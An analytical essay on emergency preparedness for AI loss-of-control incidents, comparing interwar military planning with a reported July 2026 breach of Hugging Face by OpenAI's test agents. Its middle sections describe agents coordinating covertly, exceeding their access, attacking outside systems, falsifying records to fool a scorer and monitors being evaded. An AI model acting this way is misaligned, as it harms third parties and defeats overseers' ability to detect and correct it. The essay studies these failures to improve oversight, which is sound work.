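Besides listing capabilities, a response plan needs to set out who should use them and when. Researchers have been proposing plans for loss of control since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined whether the US government could detect and respond to it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also covers prevention, and urges governments to help protect model weights from theft. Stix and colleagues focus on factors outside the model, such as where and for what purpose people deploy it, because researchers understand too little about models' abilities and tendencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and covert scheming, and recommends that executives and engineers agree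 on their response before a warning sign reaches a critical level.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers how to respond after people lose control of an AI system. It separates accidents, such as trading programs that drive each other out of control, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, automatic devices like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. Against a system that resists, officials would start with closer monitoring and isolation, then shut down networks and computing centres. In the worst case, they would cut off power and factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Before restoring services, they would have to remove the threat completely, because dormant copies might restart.

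Officials need to know whether they are dealing with an accident or an opponent to choose between these responses. RAND's players wanted this information and had no way to get it. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework but argues that the response should work even if both work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit breaker, which trips without anyone understanding why, but much less convincing for a national power cut, because few leaders would switch off hospitals on ambiguous evidence.

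The framework's best proposal is to make a shutdown less harmful. With backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, leaders could order one earlier and on weaker evidence. These supplies would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. But no government will turn off a national grid for practice, so the most drastic steps in such a plan will remain untested.

### Clarke's objection

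Untested plans can make people feel safer than they are. *Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, examines plans for rebuilding society after nuclear war, evacuating whole regions after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. Nobody had succeeded at any of these tasks on such a scale. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents" because the planners presented them as promises they could keep.

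Clarke found the phrase in Alaska. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting the library in Valdez, the port at the end of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Oil companies had plans for spills in nearby Prince William Sound before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, but Clarke judged those plans unrealistic.

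Guillén (2001), in a review, summarizes his argument as saying that organizations plan unrealistically to reassure the people who depend on them. A company that wants to run a dangerous plant needs an evacuation plan to get permission, whether or not the roads could carry the traffic. Clarke and Perrow made a similar argument about the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York State. They argued that organizations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves as well as to others, and that these organizations fail to learn partly because their plans are based on so little experience.

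Reviewing a disaster afterwards doesn't guarantee learning either. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that official disaster reports are often fantasy documents too, because their main purpose is to prove that somebody in authority has "done something".

Clarke's objection fits some AI preparations much better than others. RAND's Robot Insurgency report is not reassuring, since its players concluded that the United States lacked both a plan and the means to carry one out. The objection applies more to a company that says only that it holds exercises. The exercises may be excellent, but the statement encourages outsiders to feel safer when they cannot check. Clarke's cases do not show that every plan for an unprecedented event is a fantasy. RAF Fighter Command prepared for an air attack unlike any before it and its system worked, though its controllers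 had spent four years practising with real aircraft.

### Making a rehearsal harder to fake

AI exercises would be less open to Clarke's objection if players could fail them. That requires free play, in which players' decisions change what happens next. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a group that isolated the right data centres in the first turn could face fewer agents in the second, while a group that mobilized against China could lose its ability to communicate with the Chinese government.

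Exercises also benefit from an opponent who is trying to win. One team could play the rogue agents, with a fixed supply of stolen accounts, rented servers and money, and try to survive for a week while another team hunted them. As at Newport, the result would be weak evidence of the odds in a real incident. A human team might also think too much like human hackers, and an AI model playing the part might only imitate stories about rogue AI. But either kind of opponent could find weaknesses that a discussion would miss, such as a small cloud company that the plan had left out.

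Publishing an exercise's findings would let outsiders judge whether it was serious, but it may also help attackers. Mengesha and colleagues reply that an adversary could work out the gaps in a government's abilities anyway. This is reasonable for general weaknesses, but not for details such as the name of a power company without manual controls. An organizer could keep such details private and still publish what went wrong in general terms and what changed afterwards.

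Outsiders could also supply some of the pressure. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The estimates would be guesses, but an insurer with money at stake has a reason to ask whether a shutdown plan would work.

The best evidence that an exercise prepared anybody is a change that organizers can trace to a result of the exercise. CISA's playbook is a start, but Birkland would not accept a document alone as evidence. Organizers can check more rigorously by repeating the exercise with the new procedure and seeing whether players get further. Recordings like those the Army used in its after-action reviews are a better basis for that comparison than notes of a discussion.

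Developers could practice some parts of a response at little risk, rather than only discussing them. A developer could place a harmless program on rented servers at several cloud companies, then ask its own security staff, without warning, to find every copy and get it shut down. The staff would have to reach the right person at each company, prove who they were and persuade that person to act, possibly at night or on a holiday. A harmless program would not hide or resist removal, so shutting down a dangerous one would probably take at least as long. If the response plan allowed one hour and the staff needed nine, the developer would know that the plan was unrealistic.

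## A predicted AI failure arrives: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop dangerous agents in a real incident. Agents it was testing for hacking ability got past the limits it had set and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

Researchers had described elements of such a failure for years. In December 2016 OpenAI reported that a boat-racing program circled endlessly to hit the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites this as an early example of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

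OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model described a closer precedent in September 2024. One hacking test had failed to start because of a fault, so the model could not complete it as intended. Instead, it gained access to the system running the test and got the answer from there. OpenAI judged this harmless but noted that the model had responded to an impossible goal by gathering more resources.

The 2024 case involved one model and one broken test. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A planner who relied on the 2024 case would have roughly anticipated the motive but greatly underestimated the scale.

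### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates on which staff noticed something and what they did about it.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
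| 5 July | After an outage, responders found a serious compromise of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

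The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, which began on 11 July. Responders worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through OpenAI's network, but they let the test continue. This was partly excusable, because a model being tested for hacking ability is supposed to attack things. But these agents were probing OpenAI's own network, which was not their target.

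Eight days later, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen part of the problem in May, and on-call staff had seen more of it in June. OpenAI apparently had nobody whose job was to combine partial reports like these, as Fighter Command's filter room did.

The leaders therefore treated the July incident as an ordinary break-in. They revoked stolen access, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and went back to work. This is sensible after an attack by an outsider, but this attack had come from the work itself. By 8 July agents were on the internet and exchanging messages again.

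The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. The model that did most of the damage had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced unauthorized communication. If the company had stopped to investigate in May, the model might not have learned this behavior.

Months before the breach, two employees gave senior executives a more general warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

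Staff also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. The summary also gives the company's reply that it takes every safety report seriously. The published extracts do not show whether the two employees predicted an escape. But their warning, unlike the signs in May and June, reached people who clearly had the power to delay the tests.

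### What OpenAI changed

Before the breach, OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not these hacking tests. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who must be told of a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

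OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a failure is easier to recognize once its details are known. The company also doesn't give a false alarm rate. METR reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 agents and one in every thousand set off a false alarm, staff would have to rule out 20 alerts, and they might get used to dismissing them.

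An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the better monitoring. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents started reading secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* puts the number of secrets at 956. Even if OpenAI had taken half an hour to page staff and they had taken another half-hour to decide to pause the tests, the pause would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents reached those secrets.

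After the breach, the company paused some training, delayed its Astra model and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. But OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written database entry, reports that in the same month the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The change could put safety staff closer to the people running the tests, but it could also make it harder for anyone to connect separate warnings, which was the problem in July.

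### What the outside investigators could examine

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour at the company's invitation. They found that the agents had usually started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers but judged that an automatic scorer might detect their cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not run such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

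The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck. It is now training models to stop safely in such cases.

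*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But they tried to falsify records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts. Human reviewers might rely on the same records, so the falsified ones could mislead people too, even if the agents meant to fool only the scorer.

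The investigators could examine the agents much more freely than they could examine the company. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. The subtitle of *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

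Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Its account is unflattering enough to be believable, and it came out within weeks, whereas officials kept many near misses with nuclear weapons secret for decades. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the account omits the instructions researchers gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge exactly how far the agents departed from them. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with the ability to search training data for similar incidents. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which may reveal more about its staff's decisions.

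### Other developers search their records

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The tests were mistakenly connected to the internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic later widened its search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests behind all four incidents Anthropic found. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

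Anthropic described the models' behaviour as misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept working on its assigned exercise and did not hide what it had done. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since deployed a system that blocks suspected escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The system is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it depends on software recognizing the attempt.

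Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, 杨 writes. Anthropic searched the records of its recent tests of unreleased models. It found that models had made use of mistakes in how some test environments were set up, but had not compromised any outside system by doing so.

These disclosures suggest that incidents like the breach are not unique to OpenAI. They cannot show how common such incidents are, because each developer searches its records differently and decides what to publish.

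### A warning shot or an ordinary lapse

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do without human direction. Others emphasize the company's handling of it more. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, says OpenAI's report leaves open what controls and governance the industry should adopt.

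There are good reasons to treat the breach as an ordinary lapse, though the usual safeguards might not have prevented it. Staff ran the tests without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its released products, and they had several chances to stop the tests. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. But if each agent's chance of joining the attack had fallen a hundredfold, about seven of the 700 would still have joined, and one was enough to find a way in.

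The lapse also does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Some recognized that they were going beyond their task and carried on, while others refused to take part. Anthropic saw similar behavior in its tests. Its engineers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents as agents improve.

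Poor incident response better explains why this breach succeeded, since stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented it. That is no reassurance about future breaches, because OpenAI took weeks to understand what these agents were doing even though they wrote down their plans, left thousands of messages on a company server and caused an outage. Agents that were trying to hide from people would leave fewer clues. The breach is weaker evidence about whether models will try to escape human control permanently, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

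### What earlier preparation helped

OpenAI's security tools raised alerts in June and July, so the company was better at detecting problems than at deciding what to do about them. Its detailed records of what the agents did and wrote also let investigators reconstruct the agents' motives. Its existing incident response plan seems to have helped much less.

Hugging Face was better prepared in some ways. It detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent before OpenAI came forward, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. It also announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own evidence pointed to OpenAI. The companies could therefore connect their investigations within a day.

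Hugging Face had to improvise part of its response. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked them because the evidence contained attack commands, so they switched to an openly available model running on their own computers. According to The Record, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without that analysis. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions. Developers could, with little effort, make such arrangements with likely victims in advance, so that defenders do not have to ask for access during an attack.

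## What separated success from failure, and whether it carries over to AI

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the July 2026 breach weeks before it happened, and armed forces often had similar warnings. The table compares the six historical cases, with two rows for the US Army because it prepared for two different kinds of war.

| Preparation | What nobody had experienced | What stood in for it | Who could act on a bad result | What happened |
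|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy carriers | A carrier war across the Pacific | War games and exercises at sea | Admirals, many of whom had played the games | The doctrine largely worked |
| British air defence | A mass air attack | Interception trials, then exercises with radar | The Air Ministry and Fighter Command | Success by day, failure at night in 1940 |
| American daylight bombing | A bombing campaign against an industrial power | Practice bombing and mock interceptions | Air Corps leaders who wanted an independent air force | Heavy losses until escorts arrived |
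| Mark 14 torpedo | Torpedo attacks in war | Practice shots with instruments | The bureau responsible for the torpedo | Three faults, which took 21 months to correct |
| Pentomic division | A nuclear battle | Manoeuvres, and troops near test explosions | A chief of staff who had already chosen the design | The Army dropped it within about five years |
| AirLand Battle | A Soviet offensive | The 1973 war, planning in Germany and mock battles | The generals who wrote the doctrine | It lasted, but no Soviet attack came |
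| Nuclear weapon safety | An accidental nuclear explosion | Burned and crushed parts | Defence officials and the armed services | No explosion, but long delays in fixing known dangers |

In every case, somebody got a bad result early enough to be useful. Fighters intercepted the supposedly unstoppable bombers, torpedoes came up with mud on their noses, and a trial division for nuclear war proved hard to command. The successful organizations had an advantage because their warnings reached people who were able and willing to change the plan. They did not obviously have more warnings than the others.

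### Outside pressure and inside sponsors

Political scientists disagree about what makes an armed force change. Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) traces much of the debate to Barry Posen, who emphasized pressure from civilian leaders working with unconventional officers. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and found that the balance of power between states explained their doctrines better than the habits of military organizations did. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) summarizes the pessimistic view that these organizations protect their budgets and routines, and change only when they have recently failed, have resources to spare or face civilians who insist.

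Britain's purchase of fighters is good evidence for Posen's argument. Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence from March 1936, decided to buy more of them than the RAF had requested, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. He wanted Britain to survive the first weeks of bombing and then win a long war through its control of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper and easier to build than bombers.

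Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), argues that civilians can speed up a change a service has already begun but can rarely create one, because they don't decide which officers are promoted. Lasting change begins when respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win, work out which new tasks it requires, and promote people who are good at them to high rank. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take counterinsurgency seriously, but specializing in it did little for an officer's career. Rosen also thinks the RAF had laid the foundations of its warning and command network before civilians intervened, which made radar easy to incorporate.

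The American carriers support Rosen's theory. Admirals such as William Moffett and Joseph Reeves made aviation a respectable career, and Murray notes that even teaching at the Naval War College helped an officer's prospects. British air defence fits neither theory well. According to the historian Mallinson, few RAF officers won promotion without embracing the bomber, and Dowding got the job of creating Fighter Command almost by default. Politicians were also happy to pay for bombers, because an air force cost much less than an army.

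Nuclear weapon safety fits Posen's argument better. The Air Force removed its most worrying missiles from bombers on alert only after testimony to Congress and a newspaper report. The engineers who had been warning about them for years worked at a laboratory and had no influence over military careers.

Both theories are more useful for explaining why an organization changes than for determining whether the change is good. American daylight bombing did badly even though it had senior sponsors, a theory of how to win and a school whose graduates rose to important posts. The Pentomic division also did badly, despite support from the Army's chief of staff and pressure from a civilian government that preferred nuclear weapons.

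Isaacson and colleagues tested several of these ideas on the Israeli and North Vietnamese armies and on the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s. They found evidence that senior champions and open career paths help armies innovate, and weaker evidence that recent failure does. But they studied only successful innovations, so their results cannot show how often bad ideas also have powerful champions.

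### Testing a change and controlling its parts

Magula argues that an armed force is more likely to keep a reform if it tests the reform rigorously before adopting it everywhere (concept validation) and controls all the parts that have to change together, such as equipment, organization and tactics (integrative capacity). The eight cases studied are German and British tanks between the wars, the Pentomic division, the Marine Corps' plan to land troops behind a beach by helicopter, the Polaris and Atlas missiles, Active Defense and AirLand Battle. In all eight, the reform lasted or failed as the argument predicts.

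This explains some of the six cases very well. Sandia's engineers had tested their safer design, but it couldn't go into weapons until the laboratories, the Pentagon and the armed services all cooperated. Dowding could use radar quickly because he also controlled the fighters, observers and guns. Taylor had enough control to reorganize the whole Army, but he did so before the main trials.

The Bureau of Ordnance could correct a fault in the torpedo without any other office's agreement, but nobody outside the bureau could easily make it admit that a fault existed. Control over all the parts helps an organization carry out a good decision, but somebody outside it needs to be able to check whether the decision is good.

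Whether a reform lasts is also a poor measure of whether it works. The Air Corps kept believing in unescorted bombers for about ten years, largely because no war had tested them. An AI company could likewise keep an ineffective safety procedure for years because the failure it is meant to prevent has not happened.

Planning succeeded when somebody ran a test that could expose the plan's flaws and the result reached a person who could still change the plan. This explanation is narrower than any of these theories and fits the six cases best. Changing plans was easy for the US Navy in the early 1920s because it had not yet built its large carriers. Murray writes that players at Newport tried to test ideas to the point of failure. Captain Harris Lanning, who ran the tactics department, supported a group of students who told him that better methods must exist and that they meant to find them.

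Changing the plan was much harder for Taylor, who had publicly committed himself, and for airmen who hoped bombers would win them an independent service. But a personal stake did not always prevent change, since Starry replaced Active Defense even though he had helped write it.

### German and British tanks

Tanks are a useful check on this explanation, because Germany and Britain both experimented with them but got very different results. The 1919 peace treaty banned Germany from having tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men. The army's commander, General Hans von Seeckt, set up 57 committees to study the First World War. In instructions that Murray quotes, Seeckt asked them what had happened in the war that nobody had expected, how well prewar ideas had worked in those situations, what lessons had come from the new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved.

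The last question invited officers to report what they did not know. Seeckt also wrote that much about motor vehicles was still unclear after manoeuvres in the Harz mountains explored their use in January 1922. He approved of the exercise and had all staffs study the report.

The German army also dropped ideas that did badly. Seeckt himself wanted a small professional force that would strike before an enemy could mobilize, but the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 convinced the army that his estimates were too optimistic. Other officers proposed using guerrillas to delay an invader, but this failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, and the army never adopted it. By 1932 the army had settled on a more modest idea, much of it learned with dummy tanks, in which tanks would work closely with infantry, artillery and engineers.

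Even so, Seeckt's committees answered only the questions he gave them. Murray points out that the Germans had no interest in studying the strategic lessons of the First World War and repeated almost every strategic mistake in the Second. They prepared for a war in Central Europe, then fought from Russia to North Africa without adequate supplies or intelligence.

Britain had a large head start, since it had used tanks in battle in 1916. Kuo (2022) argues that its generals then embraced the tank too enthusiastically. They accepted a theory, popularized by the writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, that fast tanks could win battles almost alone. The army tried out mechanized forces in three large exercises. Traditional accounts say instead that conservative generals ignored the tank's possibilities, and they assume that innovation makes an army stronger. Kuo rejects that assumption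 and argues that the abilities an army loses may matter as much as those it gains.

| Year | What the mechanized force had to do | Result | How supporters of the tank explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Capture high ground before an infantry division reached it | The infantry marched overnight and got there first | The force had still shown that it could strike freely |
| 1928 | Defeat the same division, now with some tanks and more artillery | Stalemate | Slower, unarmoured vehicles had held the tanks back |
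| 1934 | Break through and destroy supply and command centres within three days | Mines and anti-tank guns blocked it | Its commander had handled it badly |

Some of these explanations were reasonable. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns because the flags that represented them were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", whereas real guns were expensive. But supporters explained away every bad result and concluded each time that the army should rely more on tanks. The last prewar design for an armoured division had only one infantry battalion, and four became standard during the war.

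In North Africa in 1941–42, British tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery support, although the British usually had more tanks and guns. After about 16 months of defeats, the army went back to methods from 1918, with heavy artillery fire and infantry advancing in careful stages. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, which began in October 1942, General Bernard Montgomery told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties in a battle of 10 to 12 days. The battle lasted 12 days, and there were 13,110 casualties.

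Kuo blames the mistake on a gap between the army's duties and its means. After 1918 the army had a larger empire to police and new obligations in Europe, but within about two years it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000. Tanks seemed to offer a way to do more with less, and officers who badly needed that to be true were too ready to accept weak evidence for it. The Pentomic division fits this pattern closely, since the US Army's budget and troop numbers were shrinking when it adopted the design.

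The theory probably explains the British misreading of the trials better than it explains the desert war. The return to older methods coincided with a new commander, American tanks and serious German supply problems, and Kuo accepts that the outcome of a battle has several causes. Still, commanders on both sides noticed or complained that British tanks fought without the other arms.

AI developers face a similar danger if they replace an old safeguard before properly testing the new one. They already use models to monitor and grade other models. If a company loses its experienced human reviewers and then finds that its automated monitors are unreliable, it will have no experienced reviewers to fall back on.

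### The problem of hindsight

Murray's warning about hindsight applies to these explanations too, and the small number of cases makes the problem worse. Suppose a feature of an organization has nothing to do with success and is equally likely to be present or absent. It would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching the outcome in all seven rows of the first table. But a historian who considered 50 such features would have about a one in three chance of finding a perfect match.

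The choice of cases also matters because, as Kuo notes, scholars have mostly studied reforms that improved performance. Rosen looked for clear examples of bad innovations in the American armed forces and reported finding none, although the Pentomic division seems to be one.

Enemy mistakes also contributed to some of the successes. *Strategic Misfortunes*, in Military Strategy Magazine, argues that Fighter Command did not strictly need luck in 1940 but benefited from German folly. If the Luftwaffe had fought more sensibly and won, historians might now be writing about Dowding's mistakes.

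Some decisions were poor even given what people knew at the time. British supporters of the tank explained away poor trial results years before the desert war, and Newport kept a known depth error from the submarine commands for months.

Murray objects to using the interwar years as a model for a different reason. By November 1918, submarine warfare, strategic bombing, carrier warfare and the combined use of tanks, infantry and artillery all existed in some early form. Planners in the 1920s therefore knew which kinds of warfare to study, though not how they would develop. Murray contrasts this with 1871–1914, when industry transformed both armies and the societies around them and nobody understood what this implied.

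That earlier period may be closer to the position of AI developers, who have small precedents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but nothing like the battles of 1918. Of the six cases, Murray's objection applies least to nuclear weapon safety, because no earlier war had included an accidental nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapon safety is also the case where it is hardest to tell good preparation from luck.

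### Predicting or adapting

If planners are bound to get things wrong, they might do better to prepare to correct their mistakes. In his 1973 lecture *Military Science in an Age of Peace*, Michael Howard said he was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on was wrong. What mattered, he said, was their ability to get it right quickly when the time came. Tuck (2023) similarly describes most wars as a race to correct the mistaken assumptions each side began with.

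The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with and recover from whatever happens. He favoured resilience when dangers are very uncertain, because a society can waste a great deal preparing for the wrong ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they prefer policies that would help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting and stronger defences against misuse.

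Fighter Command is a good example of resilience because its system for finding raids and directing fighters to them was still extremely useful when the RAF's prediction of the attack proved wrong. Weapons and Warfare's *Hugh Caswell Tremenheere Dowding* reports that RAF leaders had expected bombers to come from Germany, or possibly the Low Countries, without single-seat fighters to protect them. In 1940 the Luftwaffe attacked from northern France with escorts.

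Relying on adaptation after a failure is risky, however. Rosen finds that wartime innovation is usually slow and often comes too late to have much effect. The United States got long-range fighter escorts in time, but Rosen concludes that General Arnold "got lucky", because an unexpected German reaction helped make the escorts effective.

Quick repairs can also hide a larger problem. Griffin cites research on the British army in Afghanistan suggesting that when soldiers improvise well in the field, their army may feel less need to learn. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it repaired the damage and resumed testing.

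Planners should not necessarily avoid specific predictions, because a specific scenario can reveal problems that a general plan leaves out, even if some of its details are wrong. Murray thinks the Air Corps went wrong partly because it planned against no enemy in particular. Its imaginary opponent had no serious air defences and could not adapt. The Navy planned against Japan, so it had to consider how far away the bases were and where the fuel would come from. Rosen, however, told cadets in 2017 that it was better to decide how to fight than to guess whom they would be fighting (Modern War Institute, *Harvard's Stephen Rosen Discusses Innovation, Power Projection*, 2017).

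The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that some failures leave no chance to adapt afterwards. The British army recovered after losing in the desert for 16 months, but nobody could recover from a permanent loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a catastrophe is likely, partly because they expect businesses and governments to adopt powerful AI slowly. But slow adoption would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped while their developer was still testing them.

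An AI company can reasonably learn from its mistakes when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but it has to prevent even the first irreversible failure. This does not require predicting exactly how such a failure would begin. Sandia's engineers could not list every possible fire or crash, so they designed weapons to become harmless in many kinds of accident. An equivalent for AI would be a way to cut off every running agent quickly, whatever the reason, and staff could practise using it on ordinary agents.

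### What is different about AI developers

The US Navy held 21 Fleet Problems in 17 years, and officers had months to learn from each one. AI developers replace their best models several times a year. A company that held one exercise a year would face far more capable agents each time.

Unlike any navy, developers can also run thousands of trials overnight and repeatedly put the same model in the same situation with one detail changed. But this doesn't make people learn faster, so security staff still need practice and new managers still need to find out whom to call.

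Kuo's theory fits AI safety testing uncomfortably well. Safety teams have more dangerous abilities to check and less time to check them, and British officers explained away the results of their trials under similar pressure. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited release dates as their reason for rushing tests.

AI companies also face commercial pressure, since a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people outside the company. An admiral who extended an exercise by a month did not face that commercial risk. Armed services did compete for money, though, and in the Air Corps this made it harder to admit that bombers needed escorts.

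Rivalry can also be useful, because a competitor has a reason to look for faults. Some scholars whom Isaacson and colleagues discuss think that debate within and between military services encourages good ideas. AI companies have the skills to test each other's models and could exchange models before release. They would need a neutral judge, since a company might exaggerate a rival's faults or keep quiet about a fault it shared.

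The largest difference from the military cases is that AI models can recognize tests. Japan's navy took no part in the Fleet Problems, so it could not use them to deliberately mislead the Americans. An AI model takes part in every test of its own behaviour, which makes clean results less trustworthy. This does much less harm to tests of the organization. If staff take nine hours to shut down a harmless program, they are too slow, however a dangerous model would behave. The military record is therefore a better guide to rehearsing a response than to judging whether a model is safe.

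### Audits, deadlines and delays

Military exercises had umpires, who were often wrong but at least did not work for the commander they were judging. AI developers have few equivalents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a good one. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. They found several ways an agent could evade it, and discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers were looking for failures and OpenAI could act on what they found, but they needed the company's permission to run the tests.

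Governments are starting to make outside checks more regular. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

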